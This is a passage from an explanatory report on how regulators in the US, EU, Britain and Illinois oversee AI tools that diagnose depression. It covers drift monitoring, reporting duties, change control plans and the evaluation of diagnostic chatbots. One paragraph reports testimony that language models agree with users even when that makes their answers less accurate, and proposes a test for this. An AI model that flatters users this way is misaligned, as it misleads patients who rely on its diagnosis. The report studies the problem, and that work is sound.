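Diagnostic errors make the result even less certain. If interviewers had the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity from the earlier example of an imperfect reference standard, and their errors were independent of the model's, they would diagnose about 34 of the 50 flagged callers with a sicker population and 21 with a faulty model. The gap shrinks from 18 people to 13, so the team would need more interviews to be equally sure. A change of interviewers could also look like drift in the software. Having two clinicians assess some of the same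 people each year would show whether the clinicians' own standards had changed.

Suicide-risk models are harder to monitor because an alert can lead to help that prevents an attempt, which makes the model appear to have overestimated the risk. If a team then recalibrates the model downwards, the people who benefited from that help could lose it.

### Duties in the United States

Under FDA rules, a manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm to the public. Hospitals and outpatient treatment centres must also report deaths and serious injuries, but doctors' offices are exempt, so most primary care practices using the speech model would have no duty to report. The FDA encourages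 clinicians, patients and caregivers to report problems voluntarily.

The FDA's quality-system rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, require makers to investigate complaints and correct the causes of faults. A company that corrects a device already in use must usually tell the agency if the correction is meant to reduce a health risk.

All of this depends on somebody noticing a problem. A nurse who sees "not flagged" for a depressed caller has no reason to complain, because a missed case looks the same as a correct negative result. Drift is visible only across many patients. None of the four special controls for autism diagnosis aids requires the maker to measure accuracy again after sale.

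### Changing a model under an agreed plan

A maker that finds drift may need to change its model, and a significant change normally requires a new FDA submission. The maker can avoid this by getting the agency's agreement in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*. A plan has three parts, which might look like this for the speech model.

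| Part | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | We may retrain the model on calls from new telephone systems and move the threshold within a stated range. We will not add teenagers, other languages or other disorders. |
| Modification protocol | We will test each version on new callers from at least five practices, using SCID-5 interviews. We will release it only if sensitivity is at least 70%, with a lower confidence limit of 65%, and specificity is at least 94%, with results checked by sex, age and first language. Clinics will get notice and can return to the old version. |
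| Impact assessment | Retraining could make the model worse on older phones, so we will test both. A lower threshold would find more cases but add interviews, so we will report both numbers. |

If a new telephone system had caused the rise in flags, the company could retrain the model under this plan, but it could not use the plan to start screening teenagers, because that would change the tool's intended use.

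With the plan, the company avoids a submission but still has to pay for testing. To estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within 5 percentage points, it needs 323 people with depression. At 12% prevalence, that means interviewing about 2,700 callers.

For models that update themselves, the FDA says it would look at the limits on automatic changes, how the maker tracks performance, and how users learn that the device has changed. Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025) lists these as unresolved questions for generative models, whose changes are harder to specify in advance.

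### Duties in the European Union and Great Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires every maker to have a surveillance plan and to collect data on its device's performance throughout the device's lifetime. The plan normally includes clinical follow-up, which means collecting new data from patients after sale, and a maker that does none must justify the omission. For the speech model, follow-up could involve diagnostic interviews each year with a random sample of callers, both flagged and unflagged.

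EU law also counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. A maker must report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents if the increase could affect the balance of benefits and risks. This is closer to a duty to report drift than anything in the US rules, but the maker sets the threshold for a significant increase in its own plan.

Great Britain introduced similar requirements on 16 June 2025. They apply to devices with the CE mark or the British mark, including class I software. A company that certified its own depression tool without outside review must therefore still have a surveillance plan and write a report on what it finds.

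| | United States, class II | European Union, class IIa | Great Britain, class IIa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for a serious incident | 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 5 working days if urgent action is needed | 10 days for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat | Same as the EU |
| Plan for monitoring performance | Not routinely required | Required | Required |
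| Regular safety report | Not routinely required | At least every two years | At least every two years |

From August 2028, Article 72 of the AI Act will also require makers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk device's performance throughout its lifetime. They can include this in their existing surveillance plan. Clinics' duties will include monitoring the system's operation and keeping its logs for at least six months. Makers will not need a new assessment under the Act for changes they planned and documented at the first assessment, although a notified body may still have to approve those changes under device law.

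### How well surveillance works

The evidence on adverse-event reporting covers AI devices in all areas of medicine. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports in the FDA's public database for about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. It concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for judging the devices' safety and effectiveness. A handful of products accounted for most of the reports, and the forms are better suited to recording broken equipment and injuries than a gradual loss of accuracy.

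*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) looked at recalls among 950 devices. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Early recalls could mean that surveillance finds faults quickly, but also that testing before sale was too weak to find them.

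Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, attribute the difficulty to FDA rules written for devices that don't change. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, proposes that regulators inspect deployed devices that raise objective concerns, such as inconsistent output. That would be a sensible use of a small budget, but it wouldn't find a depression tool that had become consistently wrong unless someone was already checking it against diagnoses.

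### The FDA's request for comment and what followed

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how hospitals and companies measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The agency acknowledged that makers mainly test devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will behave in changing conditions. It asked which methods already work at scale, what should trigger a closer look, and how users affect performance over time. The agency said the request was for discussion only and proposed no new policy.

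In its reply, the American Hospital Association called for risk-based monitoring standards for vendors and developers, and for help with the infrastructure that monitoring needs (AHA, 2025). Hospitals have an interest in leaving the work to vendors, but their point is fair, because a small hospital may have neither the staff nor the patient numbers to detect drift.

The FDA has not yet turned the replies into requirements. According to its press release, it published a discussion paper on generative devices in August 2026 that includes options for monitoring in proportion to risk, and accepted comments until 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that finalising the January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year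 that began in October.

In the most practical step so far, the FDA has hired ECRI to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices, as ECRI (2026) announced in December. Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help develop the method, but he gave no timetable or budget, according to Health Data Management. ECRI (2026) also extended its problem-reporting network in August to cover AI errors, and it has begun receiving reports. Clinicians can report suspicious results to the network, but, like the FDA's database, it misses errors that nobody recognises.

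### Test interfaces, independent monitors and registries

At the FDA's November 2025 committee meeting, two speakers from MIT, Celi and Hilel, asked the agency to require test interfaces through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could send inputs to a company's model and examine its answers. Their proposal concerned generative tools, and they use simulated patients, which avoids exposing real people's data.

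The idea would also work for the speech model. A university could submit the same 500 recordings every month and find out within hours if an update had changed the scores or made the model less accurate for one accent. The company would not have to reveal how the model works. It might tune the model to recordings it had seen before, so the testers would need to withhold some. A larger limitation is that testing through an interface checks only the software, so it would not detect a new referral population, a faulty telephone line in one clinic, or clinicians who had started to copy the tool.

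Detecting those problems requires data from clinics. Miguel Amador of the company Complear Health argued that independent bodies, not only manufacturers, should take part in monitoring. Rebecca Haigler and Morgan Bailie of the consultancy Healthsperien called for a national registry to track safety and effectiveness in real use. A registry would help most with the problem of small numbers described above. Ten clinics with 100 callers each could together detect a rise in the flag rate from 12% to 18% in a month, which none of them could do reliably alone. The registry would also have to keep each clinic's results separate, or the average would hide a fault at one site. Unless it paid for interviews with people the tool did not flag, it would still lack their diagnoses.

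Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who led the development of a therapy chatbot, preferred to leave continuous testing to developers, with the FDA auditing how they do it. Developers have the logs and can act fastest. But a company that finds its product failing has a reason to attribute the failure to something else, such as a sicker population. The maker could reasonably run the daily checks while an outside body chooses the sample for interviews and publishes the results.

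Michael Abrams of Public Citizen argued that monitoring should not replace examining drift before authorisation. According to the FDA meeting summary, he said the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Diana Zuckerman said it is nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, especially for an agency with limited resources.

Abrams is right about the drift that a maker can foresee. Before sale, a company can test its speech model on several phone systems, hold back the most recent year of recordings for testing, and report accuracy at practices with different kinds of patient. The FDA could refuse a product that fails these tests, or one whose maker has no plan for measuring missed cases. But no company could have tested a model in 2012 against criteria published in 2013, and no study before sale can show how nurses will treat the tool's answers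 after two years of relying on them. To catch such changes, the FDA could require repeat interviews at fixed intervals as a condition of authorisation, and require the company to stop offering the tool if its accuracy falls by a stated amount.

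## How are the rules being applied to chatbots and language models that diagnose?

US device law covers a chatbot that diagnoses depression just as it covers the speech model from earlier sections, but how a company should test such a chatbot is unsettled. The FDA has no formal guidance on devices that use generative AI (software that composes new text, speech or images), according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. So far the agency has consulted an advisory committee, published a discussion paper and let a few companies into a pilot.

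### Why a chatbot is harder to test

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that talks to adults about how they feel and tells them whether they have major depression. Unlike the speech model, which takes a 30-second recording and returns one kind of output, the chatbot accepts anything users type and composes every reply, so no test set can cover all the conversations it might have. It can also misdiagnose a user by failing to ask a question. For example, a user who once went a week with hardly any sleep and felt wonderful may have bipolar disorder, but the chatbot will get this information only if it asks.

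The chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it is tested once on 200 written cases and gives the right yes-or-no answer for 80% of them. It might always get the same 160 right, or it might have an 80% chance of being right on every case. If researchers run each case twice, the answers will match every time in the first situation but only 68% of the time in the second (0.8² + 0.2²). This matters because users can ask again. If a healthy person has an independent 20% chance of a false alarm in each conversation, three conversations will produce at least one false alarm 49% of the time.

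Regulators look first at a tool's intended use, and a chatbot can easily go beyond it. In ten minutes it could explain what depression is, list some possible disorders, settle on one and recommend a treatment. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists unclear boundaries of this kind among the risks the FDA has identified. Tools for clinicians can also go beyond their intended use. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the FDA's committee that software that writes up consultations may evolve towards diagnosis.

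Finally, a chatbot's maker may not control its main component. Many such products run on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI system that another company develops and can update or retire. An update could suddenly change the chatbot's diagnoses even if its maker has changed nothing.

### What TRIPOD-LLM and CHART add

Two reporting guidelines from 2025 cover studies of language models and chatbots. TRIPOD-LLM, published in *Nature Medicine* in January, extends TRIPOD+AI to studies that develop, adapt or evaluate large language models. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and which of them apply depends on the study's design and the model's task. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, has 12 items and covers studies of how well chatbots give health advice. A team that used a language model to diagnose patients from interview transcripts would follow TRIPOD-LLM, while one that asked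 a public chatbot "Do I have ADHD?" and graded the replies would follow CHART.

Authors should identify the exact model and version and say when they used it, because a brand name such as ChatGPT covers different models at different times. They should also give the full prompts and the settings that control how much the answers vary. "We asked ChatGPT to diagnose 100 cases" leaves all of this out. An adequate version would say, "From 2 to 6 November 2026, we submitted each case five times, in a new chat each time, to the model version named in the appendix, which also gives our prompt and settings." Starting a new chat matters because a model can carry information from one case to the next.

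Some of the test cases may also have been in the model's training data. Psychiatric casebooks and exam questions circulate online, often with the answers. Suppose 60 of 100 test cases come from a casebook in the training data, and the model gets them all right by reproducing the published answers. If it gets 24 of the 40 new cases right, the paper will report 84% accuracy, but 60% is the better estimate for new patients. TRIPOD-LLM calls for the dates of the oldest and newest text used for training and for evaluation, but the best protection is to test the model on unpublished cases.

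Free-text answers also need a grader. If the correct diagnosis is bipolar II disorder and the chatbot replies "depression, but bipolar disorder should be ruled out", one psychiatrist may mark this right and another wrong. Authors should therefore report who graded the answers, by what criteria, and whether the graders knew which answers came from the software.

### Written cases and real conversations

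Diagnosing from a written case is easier than diagnosing through conversation because the case's author has already decided which facts matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the difference in a randomised study of 1,298 people. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the text of ten medical scenarios. People who consulted the same models about the same scenarios identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used any source they chose.

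The study covered general medicine rather than psychiatry, and newer models have replaced the three it tested. Better models may ask better questions, but the gap arose in the interaction between the user and the software, so higher scores on written cases would not show that it had closed. The gap could be wider in psychiatry, where someone may not recognise a manic episode as a symptom or may hide suicidal thoughts.

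Scores on written cases also need a human comparison. A model that scored 88% on textbook depression would only match the doctors Boberg and colleagues tested, but the same score on schizophrenia-spectrum cases would far exceed theirs.

Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described two weaknesses of language models to the FDA's committee. The models tend to agree with the user even when this makes their answers less accurate, and they can express high confidence when a question has no correct answer. Both would matter in diagnosis because many users already have a diagnosis in mind. Researchers could test for the first weakness by submitting the same cases with and without the sentence "I'm sure I have ADHD" and counting how often the diagnosis changes.

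### What the FDA's committee thought of a diagnosing chatbot

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot. The chatbot would give therapy to adults whom a clinician has diagnosed with major depression and who are not in therapy, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). The agency then described three ways the maker might expand the product, and the committee considered all three significantly riskier than the original.

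| Product | Who diagnoses | Committee's view |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription therapy chatbot | Clinician | Could widen access, but carries substantial risks |
| The same chatbot, sold over the counter | Clinician, before purchase | Possible only for mild depression, with a reliable check of the diagnosis |
| Over-the-counter chatbot that diagnoses and treats major depression | Chatbot | Substantially greater risk |
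| Over-the-counter chatbot that diagnoses and treats several conditions involving sadness | Chatbot | Highest risk |

The biggest change comes when the chatbot takes over the diagnosis. According to the FDA minutes, members agreed that a diagnosis requires ruling out other medical and psychiatric conditions, judging severity and detecting suicide risk, and that current AI could not do these reliably. Before considering such a product, they wanted close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, proof that it can rule out other conditions, and extensive data from randomised trials. They also wanted the product to stop or refer the user to a person when it was uncertain or the risk was high.

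Close agreement with clinicians is an unreliable target for depression, because clinicians often disagree with each other. A company could meet it by copying one clinic's habits. Agreement with a structured interview, or with several independent clinicians, would be much better evidence.

For the chatbot that diagnoses several conditions, committee members also wanted validated biomarkers from more than one type of data. If they meant biological markers, this requirement would rule the product out for now, because psychiatry has no validated ones for diagnosing depression. They may instead have meant behavioural measures such as speech.

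The committee was even more cautious about people aged 21 or younger and expressed strong discomfort with any over-the-counter or autonomous use. The FDA's 24-hour summary is milder than the minutes. It records agreement that these technologies could benefit diagnosis but does not rank the three expansions by risk.

Nicholas Jacobson, the therapy-chatbot developer, warned the committee against rigid rules that tie a product to one diagnosis or require a prescription. Many patients have several disorders, and people already use unreviewed general chatbots. That is a good argument for letting a therapy chatbot treat anxiety alongside depression, but a weaker one for letting a chatbot diagnose more disorders, because each added disorder creates another chance of error.

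### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that covers all areas of medicine. The agency states on the paper's web page that the paper is not draft or final guidance and does not set out the evidence it expects in future submissions. Guidance may be far off. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

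The FDA starts from a chart that plots the software's function against the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the function axis: giving information, giving information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. A score for future heart disease is information, a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs an action, and assigning a diagnosis counts as acting.

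The FDA has not placed any mental health product on the chart, so the table gives a plausible reading. The speech tool is included only for comparison, because it calculates a probability and is not generative AI.

| Product | Activity | Harm from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speech tool that gives a nurse a probability of depression | Information | Moderate, or higher because the nurse cannot check the signal |
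| Speech tool that tells the nurse to offer an interview | Information that directs an action | The same |
| Chatbot whose diagnosis a clinician must confirm | Action under supervision | Moderate to severe, depending on how carefully the clinician checks |
| Chatbot that tells a user "you have major depression" | Action alone | Severe if it misses suicide risk or bipolar disorder |

The speech tool may rank higher than its modest output suggests, because the FDA is considering moving signal-processing software up the harm axis on the grounds that users often cannot verify its results. It may do the same for software that patients use themselves. The speech tool's user is a nurse who does not specialize in psychiatry, and the FDA also regards a user's lack of specialist training as a possible reason for a higher rating.

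Arguing that the chatbot only provides information and tells everyone to see a doctor would probably not help the company behind it. Hall Render reports that the FDA thinks a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer may not make an output less directive. The agency is also considering whether to judge whole conversations, because one that begins with general advice about sleep can end with a diagnosis.

Covington notes that the chart does not settle whether a product is a device, how the positions correspond to the three risk classes, or how much evidence each position requires. A company could agree with the FDA that its chatbot belongs in the top corner and still not know whether it needs a randomised trial.

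### Testing software as medicine tests clinicians

The FDA is considering evaluating generative AI in two steps, much as doctors pass standard exams and then work under supervision. The first step, benchmarking, would use standard tests without patients. The second, "clinical confirmation", would test the AI in realistic use. Both steps would apply to the finished product. A company could not rely on a foundation model's benchmark scores, because the company's own prompts and safety filters also affect the answers.

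Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements that the benchmarks might cover. Here is how six of them could apply to the depression chatbot.

| Element | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | It notices a hint of a suicide plan late in a conversation, without sending every sad user to hospital |
| Keeping to its purpose | It declines to diagnose the user's child |
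| Expressing uncertainty | It gives no diagnosis when the history is incomplete |
| Gathering information | It asks about past mania, drugs and physical illness before reaching a conclusion |
| Reliability | It reaches the same diagnosis when the user rephrases an answer |
| Performance in subgroups | It works for people with different dialects and levels of literacy |

Shared benchmarks would let the FDA compare products, but the agency raises the problem of contamination, since developers could train their models on the benchmarks. Wilson Sonsini reports that the agency is asking whether independent organisations could keep test data secret and run some of the tests. Another language model could grade the answers if it were independent of both the product's developer and the foundation model's developer.

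For clinical confirmation, the FDA describes five approaches:

- running the software on records of past patients
- running it silently during live care
- having actors play patients
- having independent clinicians judge real cases
- carrying out a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

Giese (2026), in *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, argues that neither recorded conversations nor silent trials work for testing interactive software. In a recorded conversation, the patient is answering someone else's questions, and a silent chatbot cannot ask its own. This is true of the depression chatbot, but not of every language model. A program that suggests a diagnosis from a transcript of a clinician's interview could be tested on old transcripts, as long as they were not in its training data.

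The chatbot therefore needs a study with live users. The most convincing design would have each person talk to the chatbot and then, within a few days, see an interviewer who does not know the chatbot's result. Actors would be useful for testing rare dangers, such as a disclosed suicide plan, but unlike real patients, they know which disorder they are supposed to have.

The FDA also asks what the chatbot should be compared with. One option is a typical clinician's performance, which would be a low standard for depression. Another is what would happen without the device, which for many users is no assessment. The second comparison is fair only if the study also measures whether people told they are not depressed stop looking for help.

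In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) objects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. Lenz sees a harder problem: the FDA does not discuss how a maker should specify what a product with variable answers is supposed to do. Without a specification, the maker has no basis for deciding what counts as a pass. The depression chatbot's specification, for example, would have to state how often the chatbot may change its diagnosis when a user repeats the same story.

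### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The most disputed idea in the paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the product more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks at set intervals and after any change to the model, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring medical software to market, strongly supports requiring less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a product on one group of people and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Michael Abrams, by contrast, demands that the FDA examine drift before authorisation. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already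 lets some devices substitute later monitoring for earlier evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. The FDA may also need new legal powers to carry out its ideas for control after sale.

The trade makes sense for software whose users go on to see a clinician, since the clinician's diagnosis shows whether the software was right. It is a bad one for a chatbot sold directly to the public, because most users whom it wrongly reassures will never have a diagnostic interview, and the company will not learn of the mistake. Clinicians who review the conversations can spot a hint of suicide that the chatbot missed, but they cannot detect a manic episode that it never asked about.

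Monitoring also depends on knowing when the underlying model has changed. The FDA suggests that foundation-model developers could voluntarily send it a confidential file on each model. According to Hall Render, the file could cover the model's training data, known failures, results for different groups and commitments to announce updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. A device maker could refer to it in its own application with the developer's permission, but would still have to prove that its product works.

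Details of a diagnostic chatbot's training data would help reviewers judge whether the data included the test cases. But the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" them. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes would protect the device maker sooner, and the maker could rerun its own tests every night to catch any change made without notice.

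### What the TEMPO pilot permits

TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) is an FDA pilot that lets some companies offer digital devices before authorisation. The devices must be for use in ACCESS, a Medicare payment model for chronic conditions that includes behavioural health. Under the FDA notice on the pilot, a maker can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation and the rules for investigational devices. In return, the maker collects and shares data on how the device performs.

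The pilot's conditions exclude a chatbot that diagnoses the public on its own. According to FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a device must be intended for use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not present a potential for serious risk to patients. The conditions do not seem to rule out screening within a supervised service, since Dexcom's programme in the pilot helps screen for type 2 diabetes.

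The mental health company Limbic, whose referral chatbot the NHS uses, is one of the first four participants in the FDA pilot. Its product Unpacked treats depression and anxiety rather than diagnosing them. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes 20-minute telephone sessions in which an AI voice delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. Clinicians review patients' progress, receive safety alerts and can take over.

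The FDA selected Limbic and has agreed not to enforce certain rules for a limited use of its product. This is not a finding that the product is safe and effective, so Giese goes too far in inferring from the selection that the FDA considers Limbic's evidence sufficient for the market.

Limbic's published evidence also concerns therapy. In a study that Giese summarises, 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, a language model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Clinicians who did not know which was which gave the combined system an average of 4.5 on a scale of therapeutic skill, and the model alone 3.2. GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 differed in quality on their own but performed similarly inside Limbic's software. This is encouraging evidence that a company can limit the effect of changing models, but ratings of skill in a single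 therapy session do not show whether the system can recognise bipolar disorder.

Even a therapy product has to make judgements close to diagnosis. Unpacked is not for people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or an eating disorder, so someone has to identify them. One of its components flags messages that suggest suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others, and it has an F1 score of 0.69. The formula is:

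F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

A score of 0.69 could mean that the component catches 90% of risky messages and that 56% of its alerts are correct. It could also mean that it catches 56% of risky messages and that 90% of its alerts are correct. The first might be acceptable with a clinician on call, but the second would miss nearly half of the risky messages, so anyone judging the product needs both percentages.

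### State limits on diagnosis

State law can also apply. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act's definition of therapy includes diagnosing a person's mental health, so a chatbot that tells people in Illinois they have major depression would probably violate it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

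Licensed therapists in Illinois may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or detect emotions or mental states. Under the second prohibition, a therapist who used the speech tool to look for signs of depression in a client's voice might violate the Act even if the FDA had authorised the tool. It is less clear whether the prohibition would apply to a nurse on a primary care telephone line, who is not providing therapy.
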